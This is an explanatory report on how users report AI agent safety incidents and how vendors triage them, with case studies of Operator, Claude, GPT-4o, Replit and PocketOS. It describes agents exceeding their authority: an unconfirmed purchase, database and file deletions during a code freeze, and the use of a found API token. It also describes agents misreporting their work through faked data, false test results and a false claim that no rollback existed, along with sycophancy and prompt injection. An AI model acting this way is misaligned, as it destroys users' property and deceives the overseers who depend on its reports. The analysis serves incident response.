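# Reporting and escalating AI agent failures: what users can ask for and how companies respond

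## How an agent-safety incident differs from a quality complaint

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. An ordinary chatbot produces text that a person decides how to use, whereas an agent can delete files, send emails or place orders itself. A user may therefore lose data or money before reading any of the agent's output.

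Companies that sell AI products have long collected complaints about poor answers, mostly through a thumbs-down button and a support desk. These channels work reasonably well for quality complaints, where the output was wrong, weak or slow but the agent did nothing harmful. They work much less well for agent-safety incidents, where an agent's actions, or its failure to stay within its authority, harm the user or others. Whoever opens a report must first decide which of the two it describes, and this is harder than it sounds.

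### Agents, permissions and the parties involved

OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the model receives screenshots of a browser window, responds with mouse and keyboard actions, and returns control to the user when it gets stuck. A coding agent runs the same kind of loop on a command line. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and sends back the output, and this repeats until the task is finished.

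The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning what the surrounding software technically allows. These are often much wider than its authority, meaning what the user asked for or agreed to. Someone who logs an agent into a grocery site to compare prices has also, probably without thinking about it, given it access to the credit card saved there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access among the causes of incidents. It also mentions a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

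A single failure can involve five parties. The user gives the agent its task, and the vendor sells the agent. The model developer, which may be the same company as the vendor, made the model inside it. An infrastructure provider hosts the data or services that the agent touches. The affected third party suffers the harm without having bought or used the agent. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the data of the software company PocketOS. Rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost three months of reservations until the company got the data back, eDiscovery Today (2026) reported. Such businesses have no contract with the agent's vendor and may not know its name.

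### Incidents, hazards and attacks

The usual starting point for definitions is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these harms:

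- injury to people or harm to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Near misses, where harm could have followed but did not, are therefore hazards.

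In clarifying these definitions, Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. They include misuse and uses the maker never intended. They also explicitly include incidents involving agentic systems, such as those that arise when two of these systems interact.

The definition is very broad. It sets no minimum loss, so a mistaken order for a few dollars of groceries qualifies, and the word "indirectly" means it also covers bad advice that a person then followed. That breadth is reasonable for governments that want to compare events across countries and let each jurisdiction decide which ones to regulate. However, a support team with a thousand unread reports could not use the definition to decide which to open first.

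Safety incidents also differ from security incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety protects those outside an AI system from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. A security incident has an attacker to identify and a weakness to patch, and the victim is normally the system's operator. A safety incident may have no attacker, because an agent can do damage while handling an ordinary request from an ordinary user. A security team that closes such a report because it found no intruder has not determined whether the agent caused harm.

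Some events are both security incidents and safety incidents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text follows them. Ezell and colleagues describe testers who used an email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent give up sensitive user data without the user's knowledge. If a criminal had done this, Microsoft would have had two separate tasks, stopping the attack and helping the harmed customer. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. These were security breaches for the outside organisations and safety failures for the two AI companies, whose own agents had broken in.

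### A test in four questions

The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a companion page to the definitions, mentions two aspects of harm that are useful for sorting reports: whether the harm is reversible and whether it may happen again. The test below adds two questions about what the agent did. It is this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it.

1. Did the system act, or did it only answer?
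2. Did it go beyond the authority that the user gave it?
3. Is the effect hard to reverse?
4. Could the same fault strike other users?

Whether the system acted matters because an answer normally passes through a person, who has a chance to catch the mistake before it does any harm. An investigator also needs more than a screenshot of the last message to explain an agent's failure. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a failure of a simpler AI system may come down to one input and one output, whereas an agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses.

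Authority is the hardest of the four to judge because people give vague instructions. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, describes a developer who gave that job to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, and lost his wife's family photos. Some people would expect the job to include deleting duplicates, but few would expect it to include deleting the only copy of a file. A sensible rule is to read instructions narrowly when an action destroys something, spends money or contacts another person, and to treat anything beyond that reading as unauthorized unless the user confirmed it.

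OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives figures on how reversible an agent's errors were. Before release, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and recorded 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The reminder error cost no money and would have looked trivial in a log, but it was the only one of the five that could have put somebody in hospital. The size of the visible mistake is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could cause.

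Whether other users are at risk depends on what caused the failure. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model, from contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a misleading web page. System factors stay the same across users and can cause a whole class of incidents. A vendor can rarely tell from a single report which kind is responsible. When it can't, it should assume other users are at risk until it has investigated.

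An action that does real harm is an incident. An action beyond the user's authority deserves the same handling, even if the loss is tiny or the user stopped it in time, because the safeguard that failed may be all that protects the next user from a much larger loss. The vendor must move faster when the action is harder to reverse, and must look further beyond the person who complained when the risk to others is greater. If the system only answered, the report normally belongs with the quality complaints, though the GPT-4o case below illustrates one exception.

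### The test on hard examples

If a chatbot suggests a function with a bug and a developer pastes it into a program that then crashes, the result is a quality complaint, even if the developer is furious. The chatbot only gave an answer, and the developer could have tested the code. The same bug leads to an incident if a coding agent writes the function, installs it on a live server and takes down a shop's checkout page, because the agent acted and customers could not buy anything.

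Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a chatbot recommends a command that erases a disk and a trusting user runs it. The OECD definition covers this case because the system led to the harm indirectly. Under the four-question test, the report would go to the quality queue unless other users were likely to get the same suggestion. That is not obviously right, since the user loses the same files as if an agent had run the command. A vendor could reasonably decide to take every report of destroyed data out of the quality queue, whether the user or the agent ran the command.

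Users can also lose data without an agent being involved. Marcel Bucher, a plant scientist at the University of Cologne, lost a large amount of work after he changed his ChatGPT settings, according to Gizmodo's *Professor Reports That OpenAI Deleted His Work, World Laughs in His Face*. No agent chose to delete the work or exceeded an instruction. The loss was serious, and the people who design the settings page and run the storage behind it should handle it.

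In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged it into grocery delivery services where he had saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, and the agent moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later he got a phone notification of a purchase. Operator had ordered eggs at $13.19 and spent $31.43 in total, including delivery, service and priority fees, a bag fee and a tip. It reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

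Fowler had asked for a search, so by making a purchase the agent clearly exceeded its authority. It also broke OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask for confirmation before completing a purchase. The sum was small and a refund was at least conceivable, so the effect was not very hard to reverse. But the risk to other users makes the case more serious than the sum suggests. OpenAI had tested the confirmation rule on 607 tasks and found that the agent asked, on average, 92% of the time when it should have, so the company knew before release that Operator would miss about one required confirmation in twelve. When Fowler got in touch, OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests a recurring fault. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the harmed parties in *Incident 1028* as Fowler and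 Operator users in general.

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. PC Format's Polish report *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message that was waiting for him, which said that the deletion was accidental and that nobody could restore the files. But Baude recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

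Here the agent clearly acted and exceeded its authority, although Baude lost nothing in the end. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, stresses that the files were recovered from Dropbox's version history, which was outside Claude's reach. A vendor that records such a case as a near miss because the files were recovered will under-react, since the next user may keep files on a laptop with no backup. It makes more sense to grade the deletion as irreversible and record the recovery as luck.

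It is harder to say whether the same fault threatens others. Cross treats the deletion as one example of a consistent failure, in which the agent's understanding of an instruction does not match what happens on the disk. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the working files, and during a clean-up the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 files it should have kept. The source is the developer's own post, since deleted, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another loss, after the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

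These cases had the same outcome but not obviously the same cause. Folder pointers explain one and a mistaken directory explains another, while Cross says that neither the model nor the interface in Baude's case is publicly known. Claude's later message blamed its "own carelessness", which doesn't help an engineer diagnose the failure. Only someone with the session records could establish whether Baude hit a fault that others will hit too, and this is the strongest reason for Anthropic to treat his report as an incident even though it ended well.

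**The GPT-4o update.** The last example involves no tools. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and acknowledges that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

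The GPT‑4o update involved no action by an agent, and authority is hardly relevant to it. A strict reading would therefore class every complaint about the update as a quality complaint, like complaints that ChatGPT is too wordy. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault was in the model they all got by default. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not undo a conversation that had encouraged somebody in a crisis. The OECD definition would count psychological harm from such a conversation as harm to health, and Ezell and colleagues use the update as an example in their analysis of incidents.

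The update was the exception mentioned above, a quality change with safety effects. When a fault reaches everyone at once and could plausibly injure some of them, the vendor should respond as it would to an incident, even if the system only produced text. OpenAI did so. It finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI published a detailed account the same week. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, compared it to a good outage post-mortem, but for a fault in the model's personality.

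### Why the label matters

The GPT-4o case also shows what happens to a thumbs-down. OpenAI says its staff total these clicks to measure how a new model does in trials with a small number of users. They also use the clicks in training as a reward signal, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that users liked. Neither use requires anyone to read the conversation. Both are sensible for judging style or helpfulness, where feedback from many users matters much more than one person's annoyance.

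Even for quality complaints, the method misses some problems. OpenAI believes the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data helped cause the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In trials before launch, users seemed to like the updated model. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the quantitative results and launched it.

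Aggregating feedback is almost useless for an incident. If Baude had only clicked thumbs-down, the click might have made some later model very slightly less likely to repeat what the agent did that day. It would not have stopped the agent from deleting more files that afternoon or led anyone at Anthropic to ask what had gone wrong.

Containment, or stopping further harm, has to come first. On seeing the card alert, Fowler immediately wondered whether the agent might go on a bigger spending spree. Preventing that depended on someone ending the session or removing the card within minutes. Even that is sometimes too slow to help the first victim. The Claude Code deletion in September took 103 seconds by Cross's account, so containment could only have protected the developer's remaining files and other people's.

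Investigating an agent-safety incident also requires evidence that can soon be lost. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that help establish a cause: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools that the agent used. The vendor or the model developer holds most of this information, and public incident databases usually lack it. If nobody flags the report as an incident, routine deletion may remove the records before an engineer looks for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks and checking whether safeguards work. A report is less useful for all of these uses if it contains only the user's description of what was missing afterwards.

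Finally, an incident, unlike a quality complaint, needs an owner, a named person with the power to get the logs and change the product. If an agent spends a customer's money without asking for confirmation, the billing team can refund the charge and close the case correctly under its own rules, while the agent keeps making unconfirmed purchases for other customers.

### If everything is an incident

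The obvious objection to this distinction is that almost any bug in an agent can pass for a safety incident. Agents act all the time, most mistaken actions cause someone some loss, and users will soon learn that the word "safety" gets a faster reply. At the rate in OpenAI's own figures, 13 errors in 100 tasks, a million tasks would produce 130,000 errors. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, but even if that means 90% fewer harmful errors, 13,000 would remain. No vendor can fully investigate every wrong grocery item, and a team that tried would have no time for serious incidents such as deleted databases.

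Calling something an incident need not determine how much effort it gets. Severity levels can do that by setting how fast an incident must be handled, and by whom. The OECD paper already defines hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters separately, and it leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious (legal thresholds vary). On such a scale the eggs would sit near the bottom, and the company would refund the customer, keep the log and add one to its count of missed confirmations. Baude's deletion would sit well above that, and an agent that is still deleting a company's records would be reported immediately to whoever is on call.

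This answers most of the objection, but somebody still has to assign the grade early, based on one upset person's description, before anyone knows the cause or how many people are at risk. Low grades can also hide a pattern. Perset and Aranda warn that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, and thirty teams each closing a thirty-dollar case would not notice. So somebody has to record and count even the lowest-grade reports, and a vendor should be able to raise an old report's grade when a similar one arrives.

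## Replit in 2025 and the agent that misreported the damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor using Replit's AI agent, reported an incident based partly on what the agent had told him, some of which was false. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies. Replit is a Californian company whose platform lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding.

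### From the trial to the deletion

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts about his trial from 12 July, when he was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, but he wrote that he wasn't even mad about it. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

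The same day, he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent had produced fake data and fake reports that hid bugs, and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automated check that a piece of code works. In a later video, he also described a database of 4,000 invented people.

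Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. He said he gave the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On 18 July he found his live database empty. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes him as saying that he caught the problem when a batch job failed and he pushed the agent to explain why.

The agent's first explanation was vague: "Something happened between then and now that cleared the data" (Hackaday, 2025). It later admitted running a database push, a command that changes a database's structure to match the one defined in a program's code. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

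The command could reach live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and real customers. SaaStr admits in its own account that it had never imagined this setup.

Some accounts link the fabricated data to the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the fake data as a cover-up of the deletion. But Lemkin was already complaining about fake data the day before the deletion, so at least some of it was unrelated to the missing records. It is less clear whether the test results were related, because he said on 18 July that the agent had again claimed its tests passed.

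### What the false statement did to recovery

Lemkin asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked after all.

Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature as covering "any database changes", along with code edits and the agent's conversation, according to The Stack. Masad, Replit's chief executive, later said that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documents. The agent had answered Lemkin's question about the product without them and hadn't told him so.

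Lemkin lost perhaps a day to the agent's statement. SaaStr says that it "nearly prevented data recovery", and Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged it. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while the Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, credits Replit. Most likely, Lemkin triggered a restore that Replit's systems carried out. Vanlightly, who writes about software failures, says that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and tried the restore.

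A customer who believed the agent's claim that the data could not be restored might have rebuilt the database by hand or abandoned the project. Believing such a claim could do even more harm now, because the restore history expires. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore a live database to any moment in the past seven days, and those on the Pro and Teams plans to any moment in the past 28. A Core customer who believed the agent and waited ten days to ask a person would be too late to recover the data.

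The error also persisted after the data was recovered. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, and the OECD entry still refers to "permanent data loss". Neither the reporters nor the classifier had any obvious reason to doubt the agent's detailed confession, but a vendor or regulator counting incidents from such records would misjudge this one's severity.

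### Why an agent's account is a lead and not evidence

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that plausibly follows from the conversation so far. If the output of its commands is still in that conversation, it may report that output accurately. But it has no separate memory of its motives, and when facts are missing it can supply something plausible that may not be true.

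The wording of a question can supply much of the answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that Lemkin's question to the agent already contained the full accusation, including that it had acted without permission and during a code freeze. The agent agreed and listed its offences. When asked to grade the catastrophe, it gave itself 95 out of 100. It also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", an explanation that, like the "carelessness" in Claude's message to Baude, doesn't help an engineer.

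Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that this kind of questioning makes matters worse. Each message influences the next, so a model that has just admitted incompetence several times is more likely to stay in that role and make more mistakes. He recommends giving a brief, factual correction or starting a new conversation. He bases his argument on how models work, not on an experiment with Replit's agent, but it suggests that a long interrogation is a poor way to gather facts.

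An agent's apology isn't reliable proof of what happened either. The blog AI Weirdness describes asking ChatGPT to revisit its supposed advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and notes that it is good at apologizing for things that never happened. Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's staff, then complained that the letter was full of half-truths and left out the worst facts.

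The agent's confession was right on the main point. Masad, whose company could check, confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The confession was therefore a useful lead, because it named a type of command and a likely time, and an engineer could go straight to the relevant logs. But in the same conversation the agent made a false statement about rollback, and that was the statement Lemkin most needed to act on.

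Different statements need different checks:

| The agent's statement | What could check it | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live data | Command log and database log | Masad confirmed the deletion |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | A count of the restored records | SaaStr repeats the figures |
| Its tests passed | Running the tests again | Lemkin said this was false |
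| It panicked after seeing empty query results | The log can show the empty results, but not the panic | Unconfirmed |
| Rollback was impossible | Replit's guide, or an attempted restore | False |

The conversation also belongs among the records. After more than 100 hours of work, the freeze instruction may no longer have been in the text sent to the model when it issued the command, and an investigator would want to check. Restoring a project can disturb this evidence. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, explains that restoring a checkpoint also returns the agent's context to its state at that point, so it is worth saving a copy of the conversation before rolling back if this doesn't delay the recovery much.

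### Replit's response

Lemkin's post of Friday 18 July drew almost 2.5 million views. Masad replied on X on Sunday 20 July that he had contacted Lemkin "the moment I saw this on Friday morning". The complaint reached the chief executive the day Lemkin made it because it was public, and few customers could count on reaching him that quickly.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it "should never be possible". He promised to separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, give the agent better documentation and build a mode in which it could plan without changing anything. According to NDTV, he also promised to "refund [Lemkin] for the trouble and conduct a postmortem", but he named no sum. A refund of Replit's charges would not have paid for Lemkin's time.

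Neither Replit nor Lemkin appears to have said publicly whether the company paid the refund. Replit also doesn't appear to have published a full post-mortem. The closest thing is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a Replit blog post of about 600 words that mentions Lemkin's case and sets out new safety features. A full post-mortem would also have to establish which command ran, why the freeze failed and whether other customers had lost data in the same way.

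The product changes are much better documented:

- **July 2025:** Replit launched separate development and live databases as a beta for new apps, with other users to follow.
- **1 August 2025:** The agent gained access to the full product documentation, and a redesigned screen made it easier to tell the two databases apart, according to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025).
- **8 August 2025:** Replit (2025) added rollback suggestions.
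- **By 1 October 2025:** Plan Mode, the promised planning-only setting, was out. A list of articles in Sawers (2026) includes one about it from that date.
- **5 December 2025:** A new database system became the default for all new apps, as announced in Replit's *December 05, 2025* (2025). Publishing an app on this system creates a separate live database.
- **8 June 2026:** Replit shut down the old databases that some copied apps still shared with their originals.

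Replit therefore started the most important repair within days but took far longer to finish it. Masad had said that separating the development and live databases would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit's current guide, *Development and production databases*, says that the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change it. The guide still tells customers how to spot an older app whose development and live versions share one database. Structural changes that the agent makes during development, such as removing a column, can also still reach live data when the customer publishes. Replit flags the changes that could remove data and asks for approval, but a customer who approves one carelessly could still lose data.

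Plan Mode is a weaker safeguard against another broken freeze. It lets a customer discuss changes safely, but SaaStr had already doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze once the agent returned to building. Blocking the agent from writing to the live database protects the customer's records whether or not the freeze holds, but it does not protect the code.

Replit has also changed its support process. In October 2026, Masad said that AI agents gather the technical background to a customer's request, while employees choose the reply and decide whether to seek a code change, according to EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests*. Those employees will need the underlying logs as well as the agents' summaries because, as Lemkin discovered, an agent can misreport what happened.

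### A foreseeable accident or a broken instruction

The Stack called the affair a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup", questioned whether a quickly built personal project deserved the word "production", and suggested that Lemkin should have read the documentation. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone" and that organisations should use the controls professional developers already know. Lemkin had also seen the agent fabricate data the day before and kept using it on the same database.

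Anyone who lets an agent write to the only copy of their data should expect to lose it eventually. With an independent backup, the agent's statement about rollback would not have mattered.

Replit advertised "the safest place for vibe coding" rather than an experiment, and promoted the product with the story of an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". A customer like that is unlikely to know that developers normally keep test data and live data apart, or to suspect that Replit had not done so. Lemkin told the agent to stop, which is what a non-specialist could reasonably think to do. The freeze limited what the agent was authorized to do but did not change its permissions, so it could still make changes.

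The Stack points out that he never published his full prompts. This weakens his case, because the agent might have treated a later request as permission to proceed. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on 20 July he reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. Masad didn't dispute the complaint, and wrote that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear".

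If the accident was foreseeable, Replit was better placed than Lemkin to foresee it. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes an undated Replit post announcing separate databases alongside a new security scanner from Semgrep. Semgrep's *From idea to (secure) app* advertises a webinar about that scanner for 22 May, apparently in 2025. If the dates are right, Replit had recognised the need for separate databases about two months before the deletion. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a thread on Replit's user forum, another customer describes the agent deleting a database during an attempt to set up separate ones. That customer also got the data back.

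Lemkin's lack of a backup might reasonably reduce what Replit owed him, but his report was still more than a quality complaint. The agent changed a live database after being told to change nothing, and other customers whose apps used a single database were exposed to the same failure.

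## PocketOS in 2026 and a deletion involving several companies

Lemkin had one company to complain to, because Replit supplied both the agent and the platform that held his data. The PocketOS deletion involved four companies. PocketOS was using Cursor, whose agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, held the database and turned out to be the only one that could restore it in full.

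### One request, nine seconds

Most of the detail comes from PocketOS's founder. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X from Saturday 25 April, gives this sequence for the previous afternoon:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.
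3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request. Railway's system carried the request out without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS lost its live database along with the backups stored on the same volume.

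The deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the request and wrote that the agent had found the token on the user's machine. Railway could see the request but not the agent's search of PocketOS's files, so he presumably relied on Crane for that step.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's confession, the list is useful as a lead. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Railway's engineers could check that, but Abdelwahab doesn't explain how a staging task ended with the loss of a production volume. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code.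 Crane treats the deletion as a violation of this rule, but read literally, the rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Gaps like this are one reason written rules make poor safeguards.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from the rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

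### Two days to recover the data

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Abdelwahab publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Some outlets reported a 30-hour outage, apparently based on this figure.

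On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Cooper said his team had restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane's statements about Cooper are not quite consistent. In his post he quotes Cooper's early reply but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, and on Sunday he said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". If the repair took about half an hour, most of the two days went on getting the case to someone who could do it, though Railway's engineers may have been working on the problem all weekend.

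Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The delete request had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's own dashboard. Crane therefore had better grounds for believing recovery was impossible than Lemkin, who had believed an agent that wrongly told him so.

The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that three months of data were still missing after the recovery. But Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back, and Crane also said publicly that Railway had restored the data. The Deep Dive probably confused PocketOS's own restore from the old backup with Railway's later one.

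Two other Railway customers had asked for the same kind of help that month. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported on 13 April that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command, and asked for any copy Railway might hold. An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The next day, in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked whether Railway had a copy of three months of data. Railway's support bot replied that the company had no "infrastructure-level snapshots" beyond the backups a customer configures. Railway's system later marked both threads as solved because nobody had posted in them for a while.

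These answers are hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups that Railway keeps for everyone. Those backups may not have held a usable copy in these two cases, particularly where new data had overwritten the old, but neither reply mentions them. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the attention probably got his request to people who knew what else to try.

The first of these threads looked like an ordinary support request because a person had made the mistake, but it revealed the same gap that allowed the agent's failure 11 days later. Railway could have closed the gap after that first report.

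### What each company controlled

**PocketOS** controlled the token and its own backups. Crane says nothing warned him when he created the token that it could delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. This is partly right, but in August 2025 Railway's *Public API Reference* already listed three types of token and warned customers that a personal token could access all their resources. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

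Even a narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's narrowest token covers a single environment of a single project. If Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he would have needed a token for the production environment, and nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token could change domains but not delete volumes. Customers had asked for finer control before the incident. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, one customer asked for a read-only token for work with AI agents.

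PocketOS had less excuse for not keeping recent backups outside Railway. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS kept elsewhere was three months old. Whatever Railway did, a nightly copy stored with another company would have limited the loss to a day of data at most.

**Cursor** controlled what the agent could run, because its software executes the commands that the model writes. It was the last point at which anyone could have stopped the deletion command before it left PocketOS's machine. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also quotes a Cursor employee who acknowledged in December 2025 that there was "a critical bug" in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, its read-only setting. He doesn't say whether Plan Mode was on that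 Friday, or whether his settings let the agent run commands without approval, so outsiders can't tell whether a Cursor safeguard failed or was never active.

**Anthropic** controlled the model's tendencies, and it had already described the relevant one in the system card for Opus 4.6, its report on testing the model. Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks on a computer with a graphical interface, and in some tests left credentials within reach that would get it past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take such flagrant shortcuts. But unlike earlier models, it frequently found other workarounds without asking the user, even when its instructions discouraged this. Crane describes a similar blocked task and improvised fix, although Anthropic's tests were not coding tests.

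Newer models do better on a test of destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6, and 0.8% for the newer Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reports in a later card that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Even a very low failure rate would lead to some deletions across millions of sessions, so the hosting company needs its own safeguard.

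**Railway** controlled how the deletion request was handled. Customers who deleted a volume on its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour hold for whole projects a year earlier because customers kept deleting the wrong project and asking for it back. Cooper described the API route as a "legacy endpoint", but Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still listed it for customers in mid-April, with a one-line warning that deletion was permanent.

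The table shows what each company was able to do. Parts of it are inferred because Cursor and Anthropic have not said what records they held.

| Company | Log | Stop | Restore | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent's session on its own machine | Keep the token out of the agent's reach | A three-month-old copy, plus bookings rebuilt by hand | What it asked for and which settings were on |
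| Cursor | Commands and approvals, if its privacy settings allow | Block the command or ask first | Nothing | Whether its guardrails were active |
| Anthropic | The model's input and output, if retained | Train the model to ask first | Nothing | Why the model improvises when blocked |
| Railway | The request, its time and the account | Delay or refuse the deletion | The whole database | Why the API and dashboard differed |

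### Who runs Cursor

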